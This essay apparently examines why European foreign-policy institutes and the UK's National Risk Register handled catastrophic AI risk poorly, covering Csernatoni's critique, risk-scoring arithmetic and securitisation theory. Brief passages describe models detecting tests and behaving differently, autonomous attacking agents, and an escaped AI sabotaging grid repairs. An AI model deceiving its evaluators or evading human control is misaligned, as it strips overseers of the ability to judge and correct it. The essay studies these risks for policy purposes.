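The suspicion that talk of extinction serves American companies appeared in print within weeks of the Bletchley summit, when *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) attributed the sudden turn towards existential risk after ChatGPT partly to the influence of US technology companies. That article was not from a continental institute. In the nearest continental equivalent, a long paper called *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Raluca Csernatoni is more careful about whom she accuses. Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the American Carnegie Endowment.

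She begins with the stories people tell about AI. Some are about power, such as the race between the United States and China, and others are about disruption, including the claim that AI could end humanity. In both, the future is inevitable. She thinks these stories matter because they influence which projects get money, which rules lawmakers write and what the public expects, and that we should therefore ask who benefits from them.

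Csernatoni's answer is "powerful actors", including governments and expert communities as well as large companies. Utopian and frightening stories can both help these actors set the agenda. She also quotes Matt O'Shaughnessy, a Carnegie colleague, as saying that hype about superintelligence could divert attention and resources from more pressing harms. Her most prominent example of someone who fell for the story is Ursula von der Leyen, who read out the extinction statement in her State of the Union address in September 2023. Csernatoni saw this as a failure of imagination, because people faced with a new technology fell back on old ideas from international relations, such as arms races and nuclear annihilation.

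Of the texts found, this is the best-argued criticism from a continental foreign-policy institute. The extinction statement relied entirely on its signatories' standing, so it is fair to ask what they stood to gain. The company heads among them needed investors, talent and friendly governments. This doubt applies much less to Bengio, a university professor, or to Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

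However, Csernatoni sometimes blurs the difference between a convenient claim and a false one. She writes that debunking these narratives is imperative "whether they are true or false", but nobody can debunk a true warning, only examine its effects. She is more convincing when she says that the first step is to collect more concrete evidence about the claim itself.

It is also unclear how talk of catastrophic risk would help American companies. LeCun's charge of regulatory capture had some basis, since Altman asked US senators for a licensing agency in May 2023. But Csernatoni herself reports that the technology sector prefers voluntary or soft rules and resists hard ones. An ECFR policy alert from February 2025 likewise describes American technology companies as lobbying European lawmakers ruthlessly for deregulation. Companies that wanted strict rules to protect them from competitors would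 be unlikely to oppose those rules so strongly.

Distraction is a more plausible benefit for AI companies. A company can warn about the AI systems of the next decade while lobbying against rules for the ones it sells today, and voluntary promises about distant dangers require little of it. This fits Csernatoni's evidence well, though the EU still completed its AI Act.

The American position in Paris is hard to explain if extinction talk mainly helped American companies. Vance was defending them against European regulators that week, yet his delegation wanted existential risk left out of the statement. A defender of the objection could reply that the companies needed to look responsible in 2023, but by 2025 had a government that opposed regulation anyway. That may be right, but it would mean the talk was useful to them for about two years, and scientists with nothing to sell continued it afterwards.

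People also gain from playing the risk down. Csernatoni describes how France resisted parts of the AI Act because they might hamper Mistral and other French start-ups. If we discount warnings from companies that profit from them, we should also discount reassurance from governments that are protecting their national champions.

Surprisingly, she ends her paper by writing that rivals are pushing forward a technology they do not fully understand or control, and that a détente in this race may be crucial to "humanity's long-term prosperity and safety". This is close to Greminger's view. She seems to object more to the people who tell the story and to its air of inevitability than to the idea that AI could be extremely dangerous.

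A second article, Csernatoni's *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), confirms this. Writing in October, she complained of "summit pageantry", meaning grand meetings that produce declarations nobody can enforce. She called Bletchley an essential step but faulted it for not aiming at rules that would pause frontier development while people assessed the risks. She made the same complaint about Seoul and correctly predicted that Paris might sideline safety. No Chatham House researcher had asked for such rules. A reader who knew only the March paper would not have expected her to regret the lack of a pause, though it is consistent to think both that companies exaggerate a danger and that governments which profess to believe in it should act.

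The parent organisation in Washington took a quite different tone. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that its staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes. They had argued for an expert panel and for testing models before release, and had helped to sketch an AI institute. He also reported a company delegate's estimate that between 2025 and 2030 systems might show rogue behaviour that people find hard to control. Four months later Csernatoni, also writing for Carnegie, asked whom such predictions serve, but did not mention her employer's part in the summit.

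### The cost of thinking about the worst case

A German team has made an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) examines 81 peer-reviewed papers to find the unstated assumptions of writers on existential risk. Jascha Bareis and his colleagues work at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe, which studies the social effects of new technologies and is not a foreign-policy institute.

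They conclude that speculation about extinction makes it harder to regulate the damage AI does now. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people build AI into institutions and daily life, since any future AI will have to develop from those arrangements.

The second half of this claim is hard to dispute, even for someone who fears extinction, because a system cannot take over a power grid that nobody has connected it to. Studying how organisations use AI is therefore also a way to study catastrophic risk. The first half needs different evidence. A review of academic papers can show that they rely on shaky assumptions, but showing that they held back regulation would require looking at what legislators did.

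### From extinction to cyberattacks and competition

By 2026 Csernatoni was writing about AI systems themselves. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) begins with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared that January. The paper is about agents that carry out cyber operations on their own, and it recommends that the EU monitor such agents in real time, invest in AI-based defences and depend less on American frontier models. An agent that attacks without instructions would be an example of lost control, but the proposed remedies come from cybersecurity and industrial policy. The paper is translation in the sense used here, and probably useful, because an official could start on all three measures without having a view on extinction risk.

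CEPS (2026) took a similar approach in June, after the American company Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release. It outlined several possible outcomes as openly available models catch up. In the bad case, attackers need far less skill to do serious damage in Europe. In a more neutral case, developers of open models gradually adopt similar safety practices to protect their reputations and keep their access to markets, and Europe uses its large market to push them to do so. In the optimistic case, Anthropic has set a norm that defenders see a dangerous capability before attackers do.

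The optimistic reading relies heavily on one company's restraint and, as CEPS acknowledges, requires assumptions. Such a norm holds only if the next developer to reach the same capability also waits, and a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot give defenders a head start for long. Still, CEPS's interest in how companies release models brings it closer to the Bletchley agenda than most Brussels writing on AI, since the danger comes from what a model can do, whatever its maker intended it for.

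In Madrid, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* covers malicious use, the half of the Bletchley declaration that most governments found easy to accept. It compares the EU's AI Act favourably with AI safety documents from other governments and international bodies, calling those documents broad, non-binding and weakly enforced. That is a fair criticism of the summit declarations. It also praises the Act for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Most of the Act does this, but the rules that matter most for frontier risk, those for the most capable general-purpose models, do not. They require developers to evaluate these models and assess systemic risks regardless of how customers use them.

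People from the Munich Security Conference, the yearly meeting of ministers, generals and defence experts, write for the same readers as the research institutes. *Bloc formation?* (Köhler and Ischinger 2025), co-written by the conference's former chair Wolfgang Ischinger, presents AI as a competition in which Europe could stand out with a middle course between American haste and Chinese state control. It focuses on which model of innovation wins, which leaves no obvious place for a danger common to all the competitors.

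### ECFR and SWP

The only European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) text found is *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), the policy alert on lobbying, which a senior policy fellow wrote a week after the Paris summit. *Regulate or stagnate* says the summit usefully broadened the conversation to work and culture, brought in governments from about a hundred countries and presented Europe as a third way between America and China, whereas Torchio and Tasin's commentary for the EPC says it abandoned safety.

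The ECFR alert concedes that too much regulation can stifle innovation but says the main problem is that rules differ around the world. One clear set of standards allows companies to plan and small companies to compete. The alert therefore calls on the EU to invest in data centres, apply its new competitiveness strategy to AI and work out joint rules with middle powers such as Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea.

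The alert does not mention catastrophic risk, even though its subject is the summit series that Britain founded to discuss that risk. This is the clearest example of such an omission on the continent. Including the risk would strengthen the argument for common rules. Differing national rules are a nuisance for a company that sells software in twenty countries. But if a model could cause a disaster across borders, the country with the weakest rules would endanger all the others, and governments would have a much better reason to accept common standards than the convenience of start-ups.

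One alert is too little evidence to judge ECFR's response. Six general web searches found nothing else by its researchers on Bletchley, AGI or catastrophic risk, but nobody checked the institute's own catalogue, podcasts or events from 2023 to 2026.

Three searches for SWP, two of them in German, found no text on AI of any kind. They must have missed some of its work, because SWP coordinated an international panel of experts on autonomous weapons from 2017. A proper check would search its website year by year for *KI-Sicherheit* (AI safety), *existenzielles Risiko*, *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control) and *Superintelligenz*. Until then, we can say only that no SWP paper on the extinction warning was prominent enough to appear in a general search. The searches did not cover Ifri, Clingendael, the EU Institute for Security Studies, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) or Barcelona's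 CIDOB, so we cannot say whether they responded.

### A newer institute in Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a Brussels think tank that works on emerging technologies, including advanced AI, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Its staff accepted the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier AI within a week. CFG's *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* explains why frontier models deserved their own summit. Engineers can find the mistake in a collapsed bridge by reviewing its design, but nobody designs a frontier model that way. Engineers write a learning procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and they cannot tell from those numbers how the model works.

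CFG's staff conclude that such a model can behave unexpectedly, that its makers will struggle to fix behaviour they cannot explain, and that the damage will grow as models become more capable. They add that governments should not neglect older kinds of AI. Although the piece appeared four months before Csernatoni's paper, it is the closest of the continental texts to a reply. It quotes Hinton and the head of Google, but its argument does not depend on their authority, because any researcher can look inside an open model and find the same unreadable tables of numbers.

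Something can be safe to use even when no one knows how it works. Doctors safely prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it reduces pain, because they had watched its effects in many patients. By that reasoning, the opacity of AI models is a reason to test them thoroughly but does not by itself predict disaster. However, the comparison is weak in a way that helps CFG's case, because some models, unlike drugs, can detect a test and behave differently during it.

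In other early work, the Centre for Future Generations wrote that the models could soon pose a serious risk of misuse "and perhaps even loss of control". It has also argued that competing states have reasons to put speed before safety and that geopolitical adversaries will have to collaborate. Greminger later argued much the same.

Its most ambitious work was *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 with the research organisation RAND Europe and several universities. The paper found it plausible, though with substantial uncertainty, that AGI would emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, a lower bar than matching them at nearly all cognitive tasks. It recommends that the president of the European Commission order an AGI Preparedness Report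 with the authority and urgency of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Asking for another report is a modest request in one sense, but Draghi's became a reference point for EU policy, and one on AGI would at least oblige the Commission to take a position.

A companion study by the Centre for Future Generations deals with the objection that nobody knows where AI is going. It describes five possible futures: progress slows, AI systems automate their own improvement, a few large companies dominate, the United States and China enter an arms race, or countries cooperate. It then identifies twenty policies that should work well in all five.

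This is a sensible way to advise officials who disagree about extinction, because they can agree on a policy without settling the argument. The drawback is that it excludes any measure that would be wasteful if progress slowed, including drastic steps, such as a pause, that might be necessary if AI began to improve itself. A government that adopted all twenty policies would be better prepared for most futures but might still be unprepared for the worst.

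Germany has a similar advocate outside the established institutes. AIDAQ's *Make AGI Preparedness a National Priority*, from Berlin, gives the same range of dates and says that AGI would change the economy, society and national security at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls on the federal government, which SWP advises, to start preparing immediately.

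## Why does catastrophic AI risk fit badly into threat analysis?

A government preparing for advanced AI would have to weigh it against floods, pandemics and hostile states, which compete for the same money. Security analysts have two established ways of doing this. They assess an enemy by what it can do and what it wants, and an accident or natural disaster by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Misuse of AI fits these methods fairly well, but loss of control does not, which helps explain why people trained in security analysis found that risk hard to take in.

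### Capability and intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer described a state's sense of threat as its estimate of a rival's capability multiplied by its estimate of the rival's intent. Few analysts actually do the multiplication, but most believe that there is no threat if either number is zero. For example, France has the nuclear weapons to destroy London, but British planners do not worry about it. Al-Qaeda wanted a nuclear weapon but, as far as anyone knows, never got one.

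Analysts can usually find evidence of both capability and intent. Satellites show tanks and missile silos, and armies take years to build. Intent is harder to judge, but speeches, military doctrine, intercepted messages and past conduct help.

A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers is easy to analyse as a threat, because he has a motive and the model adds to what he can do. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security agency, took this approach in its report on the years to 2027. It judged that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make parts of computer intrusion more effective, according to Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’*. In British intelligence work, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95 per cent or more. The agency could be this confident because it was extending a trend it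 could already observe.

With loss of control, there is no enemy at first. The company that trains the model does not want it to escape, and the model is a commercial product. Something like an enemy might appear later, but it would have no government, territory or past conduct for analysts to study.

The three conditions that Bengio's team set out (ability, tendency and access) correspond roughly to the older model, with ability close to capability and tendency taking the place of intent. The evidence for them is much poorer, though, partly because a model, unlike an army, can gain abilities when its instructions are reworded. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, warned that users frequently discover abilities that pre-release tests missed. It added that better prompts, tools and supporting software can make a finished model more capable at little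 cost.

A model's tendencies are even harder to measure, because some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. But intelligence services have long studied people who hide their intentions, so security analysts may be better prepared for this part of the problem than they think.

### Likelihood and impact

Governments judge floods by likelihood and impact because floods have no intentions. Britain does this in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales and plot it on a grid.

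The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption of essential services. The likelihood score depends on the chance of the event within a fixed period:

| Chance of the event | Likelihood score |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.2–1% | 2 |
| 1–5% | 3 |
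| 5–25% | 4 |
| Above 25% | 5 |

Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious threats over only two, since these can change faster. For each risk, they score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

The method works best for events that have happened before. Even "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has identified yet, has precedents. On a common count, the world has had five flu or Covid pandemics since 1918. If pandemics occur at random at that rate, the chance of another within five years is about 20 per cent. The official estimate for disease X is 5 to 25 per cent, but it is for a severe outbreak in which up to half the population falls ill, and some of the five pandemics were much milder.

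Nobody can do the same calculation for a catastrophic loss of control, because there have been no cases. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, are the start of a record, but only of failures from which people recovered. AI researchers also disagree more fundamentally than hydrologists, who may argue about how often a river will flood but all accept that it can. Some AI researchers think a real loss of control will never happen. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed how to assess loss-of-control risk as a research topic.

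The rule about extremes creates another difficulty, because a sceptical official would regard extinction as highly unlikely and remove it from the scenario. The remaining scenario might be a rogue program that disables a few data centres for a week. The Register would then have an entry for loss of control, but that entry would not cover the outcome the scientists warned about in 2023.

### One risk, four possible scores

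Much depends on the estimate of likelihood, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials ask two experts how likely it is that people will lose control of an AI system within five years, with catastrophic results for Britain. One says 0.1 per cent and the other says 10 per cent, but both agree that the impact would score 5.

| What the officials do | Resulting chance | Likelihood score |
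| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the lower estimate | 0.1% | 1 |
| Take the geometric mean | 1% | On the line between 2 and 3 |
| Take the ordinary average | 5.05% | 4 |
| Accept the higher estimate | 10% | 4 |
| Accept the higher estimate but treat AI as a malicious threat | About 4.1% | 3 |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. It suits estimates that differ by large multiples because the result, here 1 per cent, is ten times the lower figure of 0.1 per cent and a tenth of the higher figure of 10 per cent. The last row shortens the period from five years to two, on the assumption that the danger is the same every year. The score therefore also depends on whether officials treat an escaped AI system as an accident or an attacker, and either would be reasonable.

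With a likelihood score of 4, loss of control would share a square on the grid with a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, which BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) identifies as the two most severe risks in the latest Register. With a score of 1, it would be among the least likely events on the grid. The same expert estimates can produce either score, depending on which of two kinds of average is used. For most floods, the choice of average would hardly matter, but here it can decide whether ministers see the risk as one of the country's gravest.

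Describing likelihood in words is no safer than using numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* uses "highly unlikely" for probabilities of 5 to 25 per cent. On that scale, the existential threat that the British officials' 2023 paper calls "highly unlikely" would score 4 for likelihood.

Another problem is that the impact scale stops at 5, so a long failure of the water supply gets the same score as the death of everyone in Britain. Someone who fears extinction might therefore prefer to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. If about 69 million people would die and the chance is 0.1 per cent, the sceptic's figure, the expected loss is 69,000 lives, which would justify a large effort. But if the true chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is less than a tenth of one life. Analysts are right to distrust a calculation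 that depends so heavily on a guess.

Australian researchers have tried the British method on AI. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how 64 specialists in AI and governance assessed five threats to Australia. They ranked access to dangerous capabilities first, the threat that AI could help more people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons such as pathogens. They put the chance of this causing at least moderate harm within five years at 40 to 50 per cent. They put the chance for loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and the article calls that risk comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

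The experts' estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was for "moderate" harm, defined as more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in damage, not for catastrophe. A system that escaped from a laboratory and wrecked some companies' computers would pass that threshold. The experts may also have been more worried than other people in their field. Still, the exercise shows that analysts can put loss of control through an ordinary risk assessment if they define the event and the threshold clearly, although the result is only as reliable as the opinions it summarises.

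### AI in the National Risk Register

AI first appeared in the Register in 2023, Tech Monitor reported, but the Cabinet Office did not score long-term risks like AI in that edition. The latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, has 95 entries, including 8 linked scenarios. New entries include cyberattacks on data centres and on the water supply, and a widespread computer failure like the one in July 2024.

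Officials classify AI itself, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK government's guide does not list loss of control among the most significant risks. It mentions AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by automating cyberattacks.

The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The entry on AI is explicitly about frontier models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and the possible design of bioweapons, and it warns that an AI arms race could make global agreement harder. It says that progress may outpace safety measures, but does not name loss of control. It cites the 2023 paper in which British officials described how an AI system might threaten human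 survival, but as a source for what AI can do, such as passing exams and making images.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, made no promise in his written answer. He said that AI is classed as a chronic risk and that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which does include such scenarios. The British government does assess loss of control, but as a problem of technology policy. The Register that local emergency planners and businesses use presents AI mostly as a tool for attackers.

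Classifying AI as a chronic risk makes some sense, because a forecast that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 lies largely outside a five-year window that opened in July 2026, and an assessment of long-term risks can look further ahead. But an AI system that disabled the electricity grid would be an acute risk by the government's own definition, which is a discrete event that needs an emergency response. Officials already classify climate change as a chronic risk and give the heatwaves it makes more likely a separate entry. They could do the same for AI by adding an acute scenario for loss of control.

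### Why appeals to humanity lose

A high score does not guarantee action, and some dangers get urgent attention without one. In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered an explanation. They argued that issues become matters of security through a process they called securitisation. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their nation. When an audience accepts this, the issue becomes a matter of security, and the speaker wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

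The theory is about whether people accept that something is a threat, and it leaves open whether the threat is real. "Existential" also has a broader meaning in the theory than in the AI debate, because the thing at risk may be a government or a way of life.

By this standard the 2023 extinction statement was incomplete. Its signatories had authority and wanted to protect humanity, but they requested no emergency measure. Des Browne did request one three years later, when he called for a ban on superintelligence. Neither text had an obvious audience, since humanity as a whole has no parliament or army.

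All such warnings share that gap. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, explained that securitisation works most easily between states and similar groups, because they can readily present one another as threats. It is difficult to find an audience for a threat to the whole world. Buzan and Wæver called attempts above the level of states "macrosecuritisation".

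Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why these attempts fail. His doctoral dissertation, summarised in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined three cases: the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He concluded that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world authority can act for humanity.

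In Sears's account, leaders hear two competing stories about the same danger. One is that humanity is at risk and states must protect it together, and the other is that the nation is at risk from a rival. Which story prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what the leaders themselves believe. When the national story prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the common danger.

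All three conditions now favour the national story about AI. China is challenging American power. AI companies and defence ministries see large gains in rapid development, and they have better access to ministers than most worried scientists do. Donald Trump's remark about winning the AI race suggests that he sees AI as a contest between nations.

Unlike most warnings, a warning about AGI can also encourage a government to build the thing it warns against. To convince a minister that AGI could end humanity, a scientist must first convince her that somebody may soon build a machine more capable than people. If she accepts that but doubts that the machine would escape human control, she has a strong reason to want it built before China builds one. Biological weapons were easier to renounce, because many generals saw little use for a disease that could infect their own troops. Even so, the Soviet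 Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

Three cases, one of them unfinished, are a small basis for a general theory, and the theory depends on what counts as failure. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, say that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, which is true if success means removing the danger. But states did agree to nuclear inspections and to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a similar partial success for AI would be worth having.

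Appeals to national security and to the survival of humanity are not always opposed. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, writes about nuclear weapons and points out that the two are often intertwined. No nation would survive human extinction, so a British minister could correctly regard loss of control of AI as a threat to Britain. But her response could increase the danger, for example if she began a crash programme to build a safe British superintelligence before anyone else built one. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed making humankind the thing that security policy protects, partly because he thought that the methods of national security could make existential threats worse.

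Sears's alternative also calls for caution. Hobson and Corry (2023) replied to him in *Existential security*, asking in the subtitle whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Anyone who claims emergency powers on humanity's behalf needs to say who granted them and who can take them back. Supporters of a global ban on superintelligence would have to answer both questions, because inspectors would need access to every large data centre in the world.

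In another paper, Sears asked which states have the means to destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. He counted only the United States, China and Russia. Britain, France and Germany were among the states that did not qualify. On his theory, the governments that Europe's institutes advise cannot decide whether the world treats AI as a threat to everyone, though they can improve their own defences against misuse.

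### Misuse found an owner

Cyber and biological misuse entered security work more easily partly because somebody was already responsible for them. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes a British system in which every risk has an owner, a department that must assess and plan for it. Owners must also show how chronic risks such as AI worsen the emergencies on their list, so those who plan for cyberattacks or attacks with pathogens have to consider AI. No department has to plan for a loss-of-control emergency until one is listed.

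The effect shows in how officials and security professionals talk about AI. The Cabinet Office's own paragraph on AI in that document covers jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes. When Darren Jones, a senior minister, presented the new Register to Parliament, he said that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, an article in Security Management, a magazine for security professionals, opens its account of the Bengio team's 2026 survey with deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, though the survey also covers loss of control at length.

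Analysts seem to have accepted the risk of misuse partly because the evidence for it is better and partly because the threats were familiar. The evidence is plainly better for cybercrime, because companies and police see the attacks. Evidence is a less convincing explanation for biological weapons, because the tests that led developers to add safeguards in 2025 were inconclusive. Analysts still accepted this risk quite readily. Terrorists with pathogens had been on their lists for decades, and AI only changed how many people might succeed.

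### From safety to security

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute and the Home Office set up a joint team on criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

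The change mainly affected subjects other than loss of control. The government excluded work on discrimination and speech, harms that critics of Bletchley had wanted it to take more seriously. Research on loss of control continued under the new name. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

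The word "security" probably protected that research, because a minister who wanted to please Washington in 2025 could defend a security institute more easily than a safety one. When asked in Parliament whether the modelling of frontier risks was adequate, Kanishka Narayan (2026), a technology minister, stressed the institute's cooperation with the national security community and its contribution to British growth.

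The new name has a drawback. Security officials usually look for an attacker and keep secrets, but loss of control begins as an engineering failure, and engineers learn from failures by publishing them. Aviation became safer partly because airlines and investigators share accident reports, even with competitors. It would be harder for an institute to build a similar record if it treated every dangerous finding as classified.

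### In defence of the analysts

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, has made the best case for breaking the problem into familiar parts. He attended the first day at Bletchley and wrote an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government on the three camps he found there. He calls his own camp the "securo-pragmatists" and places it between the optimists and those who fear extinction, somewhat closer to the optimists.

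Martin argues that AI creates several separate problems, some already present and others on the way. Protecting workers from disruption has almost nothing in common with countering disinformation or keeping military systems under human control, so a pragmatist would not treat AI safety as a single problem. Martin thinks each problem is manageable if the right people work on it. He does offer one general principle, borrowed from computer security, that systems should be secure by design and that those who make and run them should be liable if they are not.

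This gave officials something they could act on. They can hire people to protect model weights from theft, but would not know where to start if told to prevent extinction. Much of that security work also reduces the risk of extinction. For example, when a laboratory limits what its models can access, they become harder to steal and less likely to escape its control.

Martin's claim that the problems are separate holds for most uses of AI but is weaker for frontier models. The same model may help a hacker or a would-be poisoner and also deceive its testers. Evaluators can test for all three together, whereas a department that looked only for its own problem could easily miss the deception.

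Martin also defends the analysts' scepticism with evidence from his own field. One or two decades earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" or a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". He says they put effort into a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and foreign states steal data on an industrial scale. He fears governments will make the same mistake with extinction, a risk he considers probably remote. He cites Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who argues that limits on energy and water constrain this sort of risk.

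The cybersecurity precedent deserves weight because it concerns the same kind of official, the same kind of technology and a warning that experts sincerely believed. However, it is only one case of officials taking a dramatic possibility too seriously, and British planners have since made the opposite mistake. Before 2020 they prepared for a severe pandemic by relying too much on the kind they knew best, influenza, and then a coronavirus arrived. The Cabinet Office says that its scenarios now cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. Replacing loss of control with cybercrime risks repeating the mistake made with pandemics.

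Martin does not want governments to ignore the extreme case. He writes that even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk, and he sees the dispute as being about how to divide limited effort. On that view, analysts who declined to rank loss of control beside pandemics in 2023 were using their method properly. They had no adversary to assess, no past cases and no agreed estimate, so a score would have implied knowledge they did not have. Any analysts who then treated the risk as if it had scored 1 were mistaken, because nobody could score it.

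Emergency planners can already work partly without the missing number. The British government prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as a loss of power or water. A hospital with a working generator is safer whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI system has cut off the electricity. The approach fails if the cause keeps working against the repair. Unlike a storm, the AI system in the worst scenarios would target the backup systems as engineers tried to restore the grid.

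## Did expertise, war in Ukraine and dependence on foreign AI keep attention elsewhere?

The habits of threat analysis cannot be the whole explanation, because Des Browne and Thomas Greminger had spent much of their careers in defence and diplomacy and still took the extinction warning seriously. The institutes' researchers may also have lacked the technical knowledge to judge the warning, had no time for it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, or thought that Europe could do little about models built in America and China. We can roughly check each explanation against what the institutes published and whom they employed.

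### Researchers without technical training

If a lack of expertise kept institutes' attention elsewhere, those with few technical staff should have left catastrophic AI risk to outsiders, and their own researchers should have written little about how models behave. Chatham House fits both predictions. In October 2023 Olivia O'Sullivan said that it was not a technological research centre but wanted to follow developments "that could reshape the Global Order", according to its transcript. That focus is sensible for an institute of international affairs, but researchers who study only AI's effects on world politics have to wait for others to answer technical questions, such as whether a model would resist being switched off.

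Chatham House's technology team is small. In mid-2026 its Digital Society Programme listed seven roles, several of them for associates or temporary fellows, and AI governance is only one of the programme's seven research areas. Four members of the team wrote *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the institute's longest recent paper on the subject. At most one of the four had a technical background. Rowan Wilkinson had worked on conflict and development with the UN and charities, Isabella Wilkinson was studying for a doctorate in public policy, and Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval had taught economics in Mexico. Alex Krasodomski had directed a centre for the analysis of social media and co-founded an AI start-up, though founding an AI company doesn't require experience of training models.

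RUSI's researchers have similar backgrounds. Pia Hüsch, who leads its research on disruptive technologies, wrote her doctorate on offensive cyber operations in international law (38 North's *Pia Hüsch*). Tahlia Peterson, a fellow, studies the security implications of AI, quantum technology and engineering biology (RUSI's *Tahlia Peterson*). Sophie Williams-Dunning, an analyst, has a master's degree in intelligence and international security (RUSI's *Sophie Williams-Dunning*). RUSI also has associate fellows who work elsewhere. One of them, Keith Dear, runs a technology centre at Fujitsu and holds a doctorate in experimental psychology (RUSI's *Dr Keith Dear*).

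None of the eight researchers in the *Research Cluster Cybersecurity and Digital Policy* at SWP in Berlin lists AI among their areas of expertise. Three list technology or technology policy, and others list migration, South Asia or space. The cluster's regular survey of new literature, *WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik* (2026), does have a heading for AI, alongside many others such as undersea cables and satellite internet.

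Of these sixteen people, only Krasodomski's profile mentions work at an AI company. Profiles leave things out, and sixteen people are a small part of three institutes, but this suggests that few of the researchers who would have had to assess the warning had the technical knowledge to do so themselves.

It is less clear that more knowledge would have changed their minds. Browne and Greminger accepted the warning despite having no known training in machine learning, while Yann LeCun and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, who have plenty, did not. Technical expertise helps a researcher identify the weak step in an argument, but in this debate it does not predict which side she will take.

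Generalists can also borrow expertise, as they do on nuclear physics or epidemiology. Wilkinson and colleagues took their classification of AI risks from the 2025 edition of Yoshua Bengio's international survey, and used it to include systems that undermine human oversight among the possible causes of a crisis. No such survey existed in October 2023. A lack of expertise therefore explains the institutes' caution fairly well in the first months after the warning, but poorly after May 2024, when the interim version of Bengio's survey came out.

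### War and deterrence

The war in Ukraine may have led Europe's security researchers to set aside a hypothetical catastrophe to deal with a real one. If so, the war should dominate the institutes' work programmes after February 2022, other distant subjects should also have received less attention, and interest in AI risk should have fallen when the war demanded more of researchers and risen when it demanded less.

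SWP's programme partly supports this explanation. In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, SWP published its research framework for 2024 to 2026, *Orientierungsrahmen für die Forschung 2024/2026*. One of its four main themes is the reordering of European security under the pressure of Russia's war. But another is how states can cooperate despite "systemic rivalry", the same problem that the summit raised when it brought American and Chinese officials together. SWP could have studied frontier AI under that theme without moving any researchers away from Ukraine.

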